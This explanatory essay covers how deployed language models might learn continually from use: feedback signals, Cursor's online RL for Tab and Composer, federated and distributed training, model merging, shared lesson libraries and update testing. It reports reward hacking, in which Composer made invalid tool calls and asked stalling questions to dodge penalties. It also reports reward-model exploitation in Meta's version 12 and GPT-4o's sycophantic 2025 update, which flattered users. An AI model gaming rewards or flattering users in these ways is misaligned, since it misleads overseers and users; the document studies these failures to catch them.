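A record may not be useful even when training on it is permitted. If the record doesn't include an outcome, training on it mostly teaches the model to give the answers it already gives, as a short calculation shows.

### Training a model on its own answers

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random. When a setting called temperature is 1, the model draws using those probabilities as they are. At lower temperatures, it favors likely tokens more strongly.

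Suppose a model books a certain kind of rebate to the wrong account 60% of the time and to the right one 40% of the time. At temperature 1, a million records of its work contain about 600,000 wrong entries and 400,000 right ones. Training on these records pushes the model toward the frequencies it finds in them, which it already matches, so it stays as it was. The same holds for any model. If p(x) is the probability of an output x and ∇ stands for the direction in which training pushes the weights, the average push is

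Σ p(x) ∇ log p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities add up to 1, so the pushes cancel out. With fewer records, the model drifts a little at random, but no more toward right answers than wrong ones.

Lower temperatures make the wrong account more common. At temperature 0.5 the model squares its probabilities and rescales them, so the wrong account appears in 69% of the records. If the developer trains on those records and repeats the process, the share rises to 84% and then 96%.

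To improve, the model needs information from outside itself, such as a test result, a user's reaction or somebody's choice of which records to keep. Say users keep 90% of the right entries and only 30% of the wrong ones, and the developer trains on the entries they kept. Right entries then make up 67% of the training data, and 86% and 95% in the next two rounds. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by

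share of right answers kept ÷ share of wrong answers kept,

which is 3 here. If users keep both kinds equally often, the factor is 1 and the model learns nothing. If they prefer the wrong entries, perhaps because these look tidier, the model gets worse. Real training matches its data less exactly than this, but the ratio is a useful guide to how good a signal is.

Training a model to imitate unfiltered chat records can make it worse. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on the answers in a set of real conversations. Its score fell from 81.9% to 73.2% on a test of following instructions and from 58.1% to 51.2% on a test of knowledge. Some of the answers came from older, weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations, so a current model trained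 on its own records would probably lose less.

### Whether mistakes compound

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks language models have shortcomings that will never go away. A commenter on *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) pointed out that humanity's knowledge grows because each generation teaches the next, and that models could do the same. The commenter asked whether the lack of individual learning would still hold models back if a million copies of a future "Opus 9" each gathered a week of experience and the developer used it to pre-train Opus 10 a month later.

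Byrnes doubted that this would work. He first said that fine-tuning a model on its own output would make it collapse into its most likely answers. Another commenter replied with the temperature-1 argument, and Byrnes agreed that his claim applied only to lower temperatures. His other objection doesn't depend on temperature. A developer could let the model think for a while, write up a conclusion, and train only on the conclusion. Some conclusions would be wrong, training would make the model confident in them, and it would make further mistakes as a result. He expected the model to get "dumber and dumber" in the long run. He was thinking of ambitious, open-ended discovery, such as people inventing mathematics without software to check their proofs.

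The first commenter answered that models collapse when they train on output that nobody has checked against the world, and that agents would produce quite different output if they ran experiments, collected new data and had people review their results. In terms of the ratio above, Byrnes was describing a model that selects its own lessons, whereas the commenter's agents would use outside evidence to select them.

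*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested both kinds of selection on a model with 0.6 billion weights. The model did 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online store, and each night it trained an adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the model judged its own attempts with the help of the user's comments, its average score on held-out tasks rose from 15 out of 100 to about 52 in the first week. By day 14 it was back at 15, and it ended the year at 5. When the store's true score determined which attempts were accepted, the average rose to 64 in two weeks, never fell below 55 after that, and ended the year at 61.

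The result supports Byrnes on unchecked lessons and the commenter on checked ones, but only for a very simple skill. The model learned little beyond completing a purchase instead of browsing until it ran out of steps. A larger model might judge itself better. The self-judging model also retried failed attempts and trained on the successful retries, so the choice of judge may not explain the whole gap.

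### What users and tools reveal

The signals below differ in how soon they arrive, how often they are wrong and how much they tell the developer.

| Signal | When it arrives | Main source of noise | What it tells the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | Seconds or minutes | Tests miss faults, and a poor method can pass | Whether the result met the test |
| Edit kept | At once for a suggestion, days for code that lasts | People keep flawed edits and delete good ones when plans change | Whether one particular edit was acceptable |
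| Complaint | Usually the next message | Many unhappy users leave without complaining | That something was wrong, and sometimes what |
| Task completed | At the end of the task, or weeks later | The user may be unable to check | Whether the whole task succeeded |
| Correction | The next message, or months later from an auditor | The person may be mistaken or stating a personal taste | What was wrong and what to do instead |

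*Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) points out that even a reliable test verifies only the final answer, not the reasoning. The record of a success may contain detours and mistakes that the model later recovered from, and training on that record can reinforce those too.

Users' reactions have a different weakness, which is that users can't always tell whether an agent has succeeded. Kongsilp found this when customer-service agents replaced the shopper. Simulated customers asked for changes to flights and orders, and a second model judged the agent's success by how the customers ended the conversation. The model usually read their reactions correctly, but the customers couldn't see the company's database, so they sincerely thanked agents that had failed. Only 20% of the conversations the model accepted were real successes. After 30 days of training on the accepted conversations, an agent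 with 1.7 billion weights completed 4% of its test tasks, down from 23%.

In one of the store experiments, a few polite goodbyes after failed purchases were enough to ruin three of five runs on the first night, because the reading model classified them as approval. A fleet would dilute such accidents among thousands of other records. But pooling doesn't remove an error that most users share. If customers everywhere thank the agent for cancellations that never went through, a larger fleet only gives the developer more records with the same mistake.

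### A pass or fail compared with a correction

Suppose a firm has 200 accounts and the model assigns each the same probability of being the right one for rebates. If it guesses and is told only that the guess was wrong, that rules out one account. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The wrong guess yields log₂(200 ÷ 199), or about 0.007 bits. A colleague who names the right account supplies log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, roughly a thousand times as much. Without her, the model would need about 100 guesses on average to find the account.

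If the model passes with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information on average, when the model passes half the time, and 0.08 bits when it passes 1% or 99% of the time. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to software for training language models, gives a similar figure of roughly one bit per episode for the usual kind of reinforcement learning. An episode is one complete attempt at a task and can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

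A single result also doesn't show where in a long session the model went wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and carries on. One bad call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and checks how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to behave at that step as if it had seen the hint.

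Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, measured how much written feedback helps. Their method shows the model its own attempt again together with the feedback, for instance an error message, and gives each token the score

log [P(token | task, feedback) ÷ P(token | task)].

A negative score means the token looks worse in hindsight, so training makes it less likely. On competitive programming problems, a model with 8 billion weights reached 48.8% accuracy this way, against 41.2% when it learned only from pass-or-fail results. It also matched the pass-or-fail method's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. In the formula T × k / N, this would divide k by four, which has the same effect as having four times as many copies. The gain is much smaller than in the example of the 200 accounts, partly because an error message rarely contains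 the answer.

Kleine Buening and colleagues applied the same method to users' next messages. They trained on 14,000 conversations from a set that an earlier project had filtered for signs of feedback, keeping only about 3% of the original collection. That share is close to the 5% assumed in the estimate of usable experience, although a complaint is weaker evidence than a recorded outcome. The training raised an 8-billion-weight model's score for following instructions from 83.9% to 85.0%. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, the score rose to 84.5%, but performance on hard mathematics and programming questions fell slightly. When the user's next message was on an unrelated subject, the token scores stayed close to zero, so the model learned little from it.

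Counting bits may understate the value of pass-or-fail results. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that pre-training supplies far more bits than reinforcement learning, but most of them concern wording that doesn't affect whether a task succeeds. The few bits in a reward are all about success, which would explain why reinforcement learning sometimes brings strong gains in as few as ten training steps. The essay adds that this works only if the model already succeeds some of the time. Pass-or-fail records are therefore most useful to a fleet for work its copies already do fairly well, while work they nearly always get wrong requires corrections or demonstrations.

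### Cursor's Tab model

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, learns only from whether programmers accept its suggestions, which is about the simplest signal there is. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trained the 2025 version, using a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

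0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25% and making none otherwise. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to another part of the code.

The training method needs records from the current version of the model, because it estimates how changing that version's behavior would change its reward. So after each update, Cursor has to release the new version to users before it can update the model again. Releasing a version and collecting the data took one and a half to two hours.

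The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The model seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion. That helps programmers who find bad suggestions distracting, but it is much narrower than learning to write better code.

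### Cursor's Composer

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands to carry out a whole request. Cursor mostly trains it on simulated programming tasks. A simulation can reproduce the computer quite faithfully, but it is much harder to simulate the person giving the instructions. To close that gap, Cursor began training Composer on live use as well. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the retraining cycle:

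1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
2. Its software converts users' reactions into rewards.
3. The training process calculates from these rewards how to adjust all the weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to look for serious declines.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes to users and the cycle starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Because the cycle is short, the records come from a model that behaves much like the one being trained. The batches need to be large because the rewards are noisy.

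In an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of users, edits by the retrained Composer 1.5 stayed in the code 2.28% more often. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest. For example, if the 2.28% is a relative change and 80% of edits survived before, about 82% would survive afterward. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many cycles the test covered or how large the margin of error was. Faster responses could explain part of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

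Training on simulated tasks has coincided with much larger gains. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer 2 scored 61.3% on the company's own benchmark, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5, after further pre-training on code and large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. The benchmark and the A/B test measure different things, but the comparison suggests that training on live use has so far refined a model that learned mostly from other training.

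Programming also provides unusually good feedback. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour from someone who can read and run the code. A bookkeeping agent might wait months for an auditor's feedback, which would delay its learning by at least as long.

### Reward hacking in live use

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to capture. Jackson and colleagues report two cases from Composer's training on live use.

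The first arose because Cursor initially discarded any record in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 1, and the chance of success is 10%. A real attempt then has an expected reward of −0.8, while an invalid call leads to no reward, positive or negative. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as failures.

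In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. It began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking, and the rate of editing fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilized the rate. Giving the Tab model zero reward for doing nothing was meant to encourage restraint, but a similar rule let Composer avoid the work it had been asked to do.

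Jackson and colleagues argue that live use makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch. The model can learn to exploit every part of the system that turns its behavior into rewards. In a simulation, an exploit just raises the score, but users who need working code complain, and developers can treat each complaint as a bug report. This argument is reasonable for faults that users notice, such as an agent that keeps asking questions. It is less reassuring if users can't check the work, as with the airline customers, or if they like the fault, as when a 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users.

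### Turning sessions into lessons first

Many workplaces have no score to exploit or learn from, only text about what happened. Online Experiential Learning is a method that uses only that text. It records lessons as notes and then trains them into the model's weights (Dong, Ye and colleagues, *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, March 2026).

First, the model does its work and the developer collects the records. The model then reads them one at a time and writes down general lessons, adding each to the list it has so far. In the last stage, the developer uses the same model in two roles. A teacher has the lessons in its context, and a student does not. The student writes a response, and at each token training reduces

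KL(student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities),

a measure of how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. Eventually the student behaves as if it had read the lessons, and the developer can release it to collect the next round of records. The developer needs only the records and no access to the user's own systems, which would matter for a firm that won't let outsiders into its accounts.

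Dong and colleagues tested the method on two small text games without telling the models the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid of nine squares, two of which are holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. After every move, the model receives a text description of what happened.

| Model and game | Source of experience | Success with it in context | Success after training |
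|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, Sokoban | None | 7.5% | – |
| | Raw records | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| | Written lessons | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| 1.7 billion weights, Frozen Lake | None | 7.3% | – |
| | Lessons from a larger model | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| | Its own lessons | 23.8% | 31.1% |

Training on raw records barely improved the Sokoban model's success rate, while training on written lessons nearly tripled it. The trained model also did better than the one that was given the lessons in its context. The smaller model learned more from its own lessons than from a larger model's, perhaps because the larger model's strategies were too difficult for it. Giving one model's lessons to another may therefore help less than a developer hopes.

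The absolute results are still low, with the Sokoban model failing nearly four games in five. The games also suit the method because their rules fit into a few sentences. Tacit knowledge would mostly be lost, because the teacher can pass on only what is in the notes.

Nobody checks the lessons before the model trains on them, so Byrnes's worry applies here too. In Frozen Lake, a player who follows a false rule soon falls into a hole, and the fall appears in the next round of records. But a false rule about rebates could stay in the weights through many retraining cycles before an auditor found the errors it caused.

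## Combining what many copies have learned

Once the records carry a training signal, the developer still has to combine the lessons of many copies in one model. It can train centrally on the pooled records, average the weight changes from each copy's training, merge models that have finished training separately, or share written lessons without changing the weights.

| Method | What travels | What gets lost | When to choose it |
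|---|---|---|---|
| Central training | The records | Little, though new lessons can displace old ones | When the developer may hold the records |
| Averaging weight changes | Weight changes, many times during training | Nothing if copies average after every step, more the longer they train apart | When records can't leave their site, or the computers are far apart |
| Merging finished models | One set of weights or one adapter per model, once | Lessons that only a few of the models learned | When the models exist but the records are out of reach |
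| Sharing written lessons | A few sentences or lines of code | Whatever nobody can put into words or code | When a lesson is easy to state, or nobody can change the weights |

### Pooling the records

For a language model, records are far easier to move than weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes,

and a copy that trained separately would have to send that much every time it shared its weights in full. The 4 million words that an employee takes in during a year at work come to about 20 megabytes, or a hundred-thousandth as much. Even the trillion tokens a month that the earlier estimate left for all of Google's products would fit into about 3.5 terabytes, which is less than two copies' weights.

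Pooled records also let the developer correct its own mistakes. If a reward turns out to be flawed, as Cursor's did, the developer can rescore the stored records, but it can't rescore a weight change made using the flawed reward.

A well-known weakness of central training is that lessons from new records can overwrite older abilities. The usual remedy is to mix in some of the older material. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Covenant-72B* when they fine-tuned a model for conversation. In the second stage they added 20% ordinary web text of the kind the model had seen in pre-training.

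### Averaging at the same weights

Hinton had copies averaging their weight changes, not pooling their records. Whether this works depends on how long the copies train before they average.

Suppose they take a single step. A gradient lists how much the model's error would rise or fall with a small change in each weight, and a training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error. If copy i holds n_i of the n examples and F_i is its average error, the average error over all the examples is

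F(w) = Σ (n_i ÷ n) F_i(w),

and therefore

∇F(w) = Σ (n_i ÷ n) ∇F_i(w).

The weighted average of the copies' gradients is exactly the gradient of one large batch containing all their examples. Computers in a data center average gradients this way at every step, so Hinton's claim holds exactly there. But the equation holds only if every copy calculates its gradient at the same weights w. After one step without averaging, the copies have different weights and the equation no longer applies.

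A model with a single weight is enough to show the difference. Say copy A's error is ½w² and copy B's is 4.5(w − 10)². If each trains alone until it can't improve, A ends at 0 and B at 10, and the average of the two is 5. The slope of their combined error is

w + 9(w − 10) = 10w − 90,

which is zero at w = 9.

| Weight | A's error | B's error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (A alone) | 0 | 450 | 450 |
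| 5 (the average) | 12.5 | 112.5 | 125 |
| 9 (best for both) | 40.5 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 10 (B alone) | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Here averaging the final weights gives a worse result than using B's model for everything. B's error rises nine times as steeply as A's, a difference that the gradients reflect but the final weights don't. Starting from w = 0, A's gradient is 0 and B's is −90, so with a step size of 0.1 the averaged step moves the weight to 4.5. The next two steps take it to 6.75 and about 7.9, and it keeps approaching 9. If the two errors were equally steep, averaging the final weights would give the right answer, 5.

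### Federated averaging

Between these two extremes, copies can train for a while, average their weights, and start again from the result. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed this for phones, where the most useful records include everything a person types. The algorithm, federated averaging, works as follows.

1. A server picks a random group of phones and sends them the current weights.
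2. Each phone trains the model on its own data, often for several passes.
3. Each phone sends its new weights back, and the data stays where it is.
4. The server averages the weights, giving each phone influence in proportion to its number of examples.
5. The server starts the next round from the average.

This took 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than averaging gradients after every step, a reduction that matters on a slow connection.

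McMahan and colleagues also tested averaging separately trained models. They trained two small networks to recognize handwritten digits, each on its own random sample of 600 images from the same collection. When the networks started from different random weights, their average performed much worse than either network. When they started from the same weights, the average performed better on the full collection than either network. Copies in a fleet start from the same weights, which is the favorable case. But the two networks' images came from the same collection, so this test doesn't show what happens when one copy works for a hospital and another for a warehouse.

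Differing data is the known trouble with federated averaging. The example of A and B shows how it arises. With a step size of 0.1, s steps of separate training multiply A's weight by 0.9^s and multiply B's distance from 10 by 0.1^s. The rounds stop making progress at the weight where averaging leads back to the starting point:

w = ½ [0.9^s w + 10 − 0.1^s (10 − w)].

| Steps between averages | Weight where training settles |
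|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 6.1 |
| 30 | 5.1 |

Extra rounds don't help, because the process has already settled in the wrong place. Researchers call this client drift. Smaller steps reduce it. With a step size of 0.001, the copies can take 30 steps between averages and still settle at 8.9. How far off they settle depends on how far the copies move apart before they average, not on the number of steps as such.

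The phones' models stay similar when they are averaged often. This may be why McMahan and colleagues reported that their method coped well with phones whose data differed, even though in theory one phone's data can be an arbitrarily poor guide to everyone's.

Keeping the records on the phone doesn't make them fully private. McMahan and colleagues point out that in a simple model that counts words, the gradient reveals exactly which words the user has typed, so a developer may still need differential privacy. The developer also can't read the records to find out why an update went wrong. A chatbot developer would gain little from the method, since the conversations already pass through its computers and hardly any customer could train a trillion-weight model on its own. The method makes more sense for phones and cars, or for a large firm that lets weight changes, but not files, leave its data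 center.

### Training across distant sites

Developers may also average less often because the chips for one training run don't all fit in one place. The main family of methods for this is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Each site trains its own copy for a number of steps and calculates how much its weights have changed. A central program averages these changes and adds momentum, meaning that it continues partly in the direction of earlier rounds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that momentum gives much better models than plain averaging of the weights. Developers who use these methods have therefore also moved away from the simple average that Hinton described. In the example of A and B, momentum would change how fast the weight settles but not its final value.

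Their version also stops sites from waiting for each other. Once a minimum number of sites have reported, the central program allows a short grace period for the rest and then goes ahead, giving more influence to sites that have processed more text. The resulting models, with up to 9 billion weights, matched conventionally trained ones. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) adds that Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have been on such links.

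At those speeds, sending the full 2 terabytes of a trillion-weight model would take between 53 minutes and 2.2 hours. Compression can greatly reduce the amount of data sent. In the pre-training of Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights, each participant trained for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, and then sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, rounded to two bits each. It carried most of the remainder over to the next round. The message was more than 146 times smaller than one containing every change at 32 bits, and an exchange took 70 seconds on average. The same compression would shrink a trillion-weight exchange from 4 terabytes at 32 bits to about 27 gigabytes.

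The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Meta's centrally trained Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that had seen nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6% but did somewhat better on several tests of common sense. *Agora* (2026) describes a run on much less powerful equipment, in which 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics chips and home-style internet connections, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over 40 days. They got 63% as much training out of their computing power as a data center would have, and the model came close to a centrally trained one.

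Slow links are therefore no longer a serious obstacle to training one model in many places, at least at these sizes. The runs are weaker evidence about pooling different kinds of work, because the organizers divided general text among the participants and each saw roughly the same mixture. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a report on how governments might oversee such runs, states that DiLoCo-style methods don't lose quality when the sites' data differ. That is plausible for sites that exchange changes every few minutes, but much less safe to assume for copies that learn separately for a month. Lidin and colleagues report that even in ordinary pre-training, exchanging every 100 steps instead of every 30 reduces quality somewhat.

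Hinton's claim is right about copies that average their weight changes often, which is how developers already train models. It doesn't apply to the copies that do the bookkeeping for a thousand firms, because they produce text without changing their weights. If each copy did train on its own firm's records for months, a simple average could lose much of what they had learned.

### Merging finished models

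A developer that gave each customer its own adapter would end up with copies that had trained apart for a long time. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel concedes that pooling weights that were changed separately may be technically harder than updating one user's weights, but expects researchers to solve the problem.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) report the best measurements so far in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They took base models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and trained nine specialists from each: five in branches of mathematics, three in sciences and one in programming. They then made 10,866 merged models from different combinations of the specialists. The simplest merging method adds the average of the specialists' weight changes to the base model. The other methods trim, mask or rescale the changes.

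With m specialists, the average prediction error followed

L(m) = L∞ + A ÷ (m + b),

where L∞ is a floor that merging can't get below, A sets how much there is to gain, and b is a small correction. Five specialists brought 85% of the improvement that all nine brought, and six brought 90%. If b is zero, nine specialists have closed eight-ninths of the gap between a single specialist and the floor. Another thousand could gain no more than the last ninth.

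Each specialist's weight change has a part that they all share and a part of its own. The curve flattens because, as m grows, the individual parts increasingly cancel out and the shared part stays. The floor is the error that remains with the shared part alone. Merging more models therefore makes the result more dependable, but it doesn't add up everything they have learned. If one firm's copy learned about an odd rebate through a weight change v, and 999 other copies learned nothing about it, a simple average retains only v ÷ 1,000. Central training can instead keep adjusting the weights until the model also gets that firm's records right, provided nothing in the other records contradicts them.

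Merging works well for lessons that the models have in common. Wang and colleagues found that it performed nearly as well as training one model on all the subjects together, and it took almost no computing. The choice of merging method mattered less as they merged more models. At 32 billion weights, the methods differed by no more than about 2% once eight specialists were merged. Larger models were also easier to merge. They could reach a lower minimum error, and they needed fewer specialists to get near it.

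The specialists, though, were trained on clean solutions written by a single AI model, DeepSeek-R1, and an office's records are much messier. Wang and colleagues also covered no more than 16 subjects, so applying the formula to a thousand firms is an extrapolation. On practical tests, as opposed to prediction error, the gains mostly leveled off after about three specialists.

### Sharing lessons as text

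Written lessons avoid this arithmetic, since one copy's note can be stored beside another's without changing it. They also work for customers who have no access to the weights. However, a large collection is hard to keep useful.

In *Experience Scaling*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a shared store for copies of Llama 3. Each copy condenses what it has come across into short entries and sends them to a server. Before answering a question, a copy looks up entries with similar wording. In one test, several copies drew exam questions from the same subject, and each could use what the others had stored. Accuracy rose over the first rounds, then leveled off as the store filled up. Most of the rise was probably recall, because the same questions were repeated. On biology questions that were not in the store, the condensed entries improved accuracy by 4.6% over the model alone and by 3%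 over a store of unprocessed memories. That test used a fifth of the questions in one school subject, so the gain may reflect only a few more correct answers.

Without upkeep, the store eventually made the model worse. Yin and colleagues had the server combine very similar entries, which helped in most subjects, but combining too freely removed details the model needed. In college biology even moderate combining did harm, perhaps because the questions are so specific that few lessons carry over. A store of bookkeeping lessons would include both general entries, such as tax rules, and specific ones, such as exceptions for a single client.

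EvoLib, a Microsoft system, maintains its library more carefully, without changing the underlying model (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library*, 2026). The model draws some lessons from the library, attempts a task several times and judges its own attempts. It then extracts new lessons, which can be working code or advice, and combines each with the most similar existing entry if the two fit together. Finally, the system gives more weight to lessons that led to good attempts or to other useful lessons, so poor ones gradually drop out of use.

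Making several attempts at a problem helps even without a library, so a fair test compares the library with methods that use the same amount of computing on each problem separately.

| Test | Model alone | Best method without shared lessons | EvoLib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 57.0% | 74.2% | 77.4% |
| Practical programming | 29.7% | 37.2% | 40.8% |
| Competitive programming | 58.8% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
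| Planning tasks | 62.8% | – | 72.8% |
| Simulated science experiments | 53.3% | – | 57.4% |

Most of the gain in mathematics and programming came from the extra attempts, and shared lessons added between zero and four percentage points. The library helped more with the planning tasks, which the model could attempt only once. In practical programming, a shared library also beat a separate library for each problem, which is direct evidence that lessons from one task helped with others. But lessons were shared only between tasks in a single series, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether lessons from one customer's copy help another customer's copy.

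Cruder libraries can hurt performance. When the model could look up complete records of its past attempts, its success rate on the planning tasks fell to 39.4%, from 62.8% with no memory. Xu and colleagues describe how repeated rewriting can also spoil a lesson by removing the conditions under which it applies. "Put this client's rebates in a separate account" might become "put rebates in a separate account", and every other firm's copy would then have a rule that is wrong for its books.

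### The saxophone objection

Patel imagines a line of saxophone students, each leaving notes for the next. He argues that however long the line gets, even a perfect library of notes would not let the next student play well at the first try, because at some point the experience has to accumulate in a brain.

The best reply is that a copy is already trained, like a professional clarinetist who picks up a saxophone and can learn a great deal from a page on the differences. A trained bookkeeping model likewise needs to know how this firm departs from the usual practice, and much of that fits into notes. Notes can also include working programs. One copy can give another a tested program for matching invoices to payments, and it will run correctly the first time, whereas a music teacher can't hand a student a finished finger movement. Models may also get better at using notes. *When Memories Get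 Good* observes that earlier models kept bringing up stored notes where they didn't belong, that newer ones do this less, and that training specifically for the use of notes should help further.

This reply doesn't work for every skill. The accountant probably couldn't write down how she tells which odd figures are worth a phone call. A copy would need its weights trained on many examples of such figures and what the calls turned up. Patel is right that notes aren't enough for that kind of skill. But his example isn't an argument against central training, because his students have separate brains. Central training would be like putting every student's practice into one shared brain, so that the next student could already play.

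## Testing an update before every copy runs it

When a developer trains one shared model on everyone's records, every copy gets the model's mistakes along with its skills. If the accountant gets into the habit of posting rebates to the wrong account, only her own firm's books suffer. Suppose each of a thousand accountants has a 1% chance of picking up that habit in a year. About ten firms will end up with wrong books. Now suppose a thousand copies run one model, which the developer updates once a year, and each update has a 1% chance of introducing the same fault. The yearly average is still ten firms, but in most years no firm is affected and in about one year in a hundred all of them are. If the developer releases 100 updates a year, the chance of at least one bad update is

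1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

A fault in every copy is also harder to notice. An auditor who sees many firms may spot the ten that record rebates differently from the rest, but if all thousand make the same entry, the auditor has nothing to compare it with. The fault is easier to correct, though, because one new release fixes every copy, while ten accountants would each have to unlearn the habit.

### The usual checks

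Developers test an update in stages, and the later stages expose more people to it.

| Check | What the developer does | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test suites | Runs the new version on stored questions and tasks | Faults nobody thought to test for |
| Comparison with the old version | Asks people or a scoring model which version's answers are better | Faults that appeal to the judge |
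| Release to a small share of users | Compares these users' behavior with everyone else's | Rare faults, and harm that appears after the trial |
| Monitoring | Watches complaints and usage after full release | Faults that users like or can't see |
| Rollback | Goes back to the old weights | Harm already done |

Small trials can miss rare faults. If a fault affects a share p of sessions, the chance that a trial of n sessions contains no example of it is (1 − p)^n. A trial of 100,000 sessions therefore has about a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs in one session in a million. If the update then went to a fleet that handles 100 million sessions a day, the fault would occur about 100 times a day.

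Meta used most of these checks on a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model, eight of which came after the public launch in July 2024. Each new version first had to pass standard benchmarks, automated safety tests and a review by testers who tried to provoke bad behavior. Meta also compared each new version with the previous one using reward models, which predict which of two answers people will prefer. It then ran a seven-day trial, typically giving the new version to 10% of users and comparing them with another 10% who kept the old one. Seven of the eight post-launch versions increased engagement, meaning how regularly people used the characters and how much.

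Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its answers above the old version's in 70.7% of comparisons, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from Meta's own testers, the rate was only 43.7%. In the trial, the number of regular users of the characters hardly changed, and engagement among people who used them fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model toward answers the reward model couldn't score reliably. Meta now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%.

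The trial revealed this fault because it measured what people did, which the reward model had only predicted. But engagement is a doubtful measure of whether a model is good for its users, and a model that flatters them could easily pass such a trial.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. It finished the release the next day. The new version was sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

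The update combined several changes, some meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favor agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

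The new version generally did well on the fixed tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk with each model before release said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI weighed the good results against a few testers' impressions and released the update.

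The trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs ratings, usage and people's preferences between answers. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up will probably get better thumbs ratings whether or not its advice has improved.

OpenAI watched the early reactions over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so most users had the update for three to five days. The rollback couldn't undo anything they had done on the updated model's advice, and it also removed whatever the update had improved.

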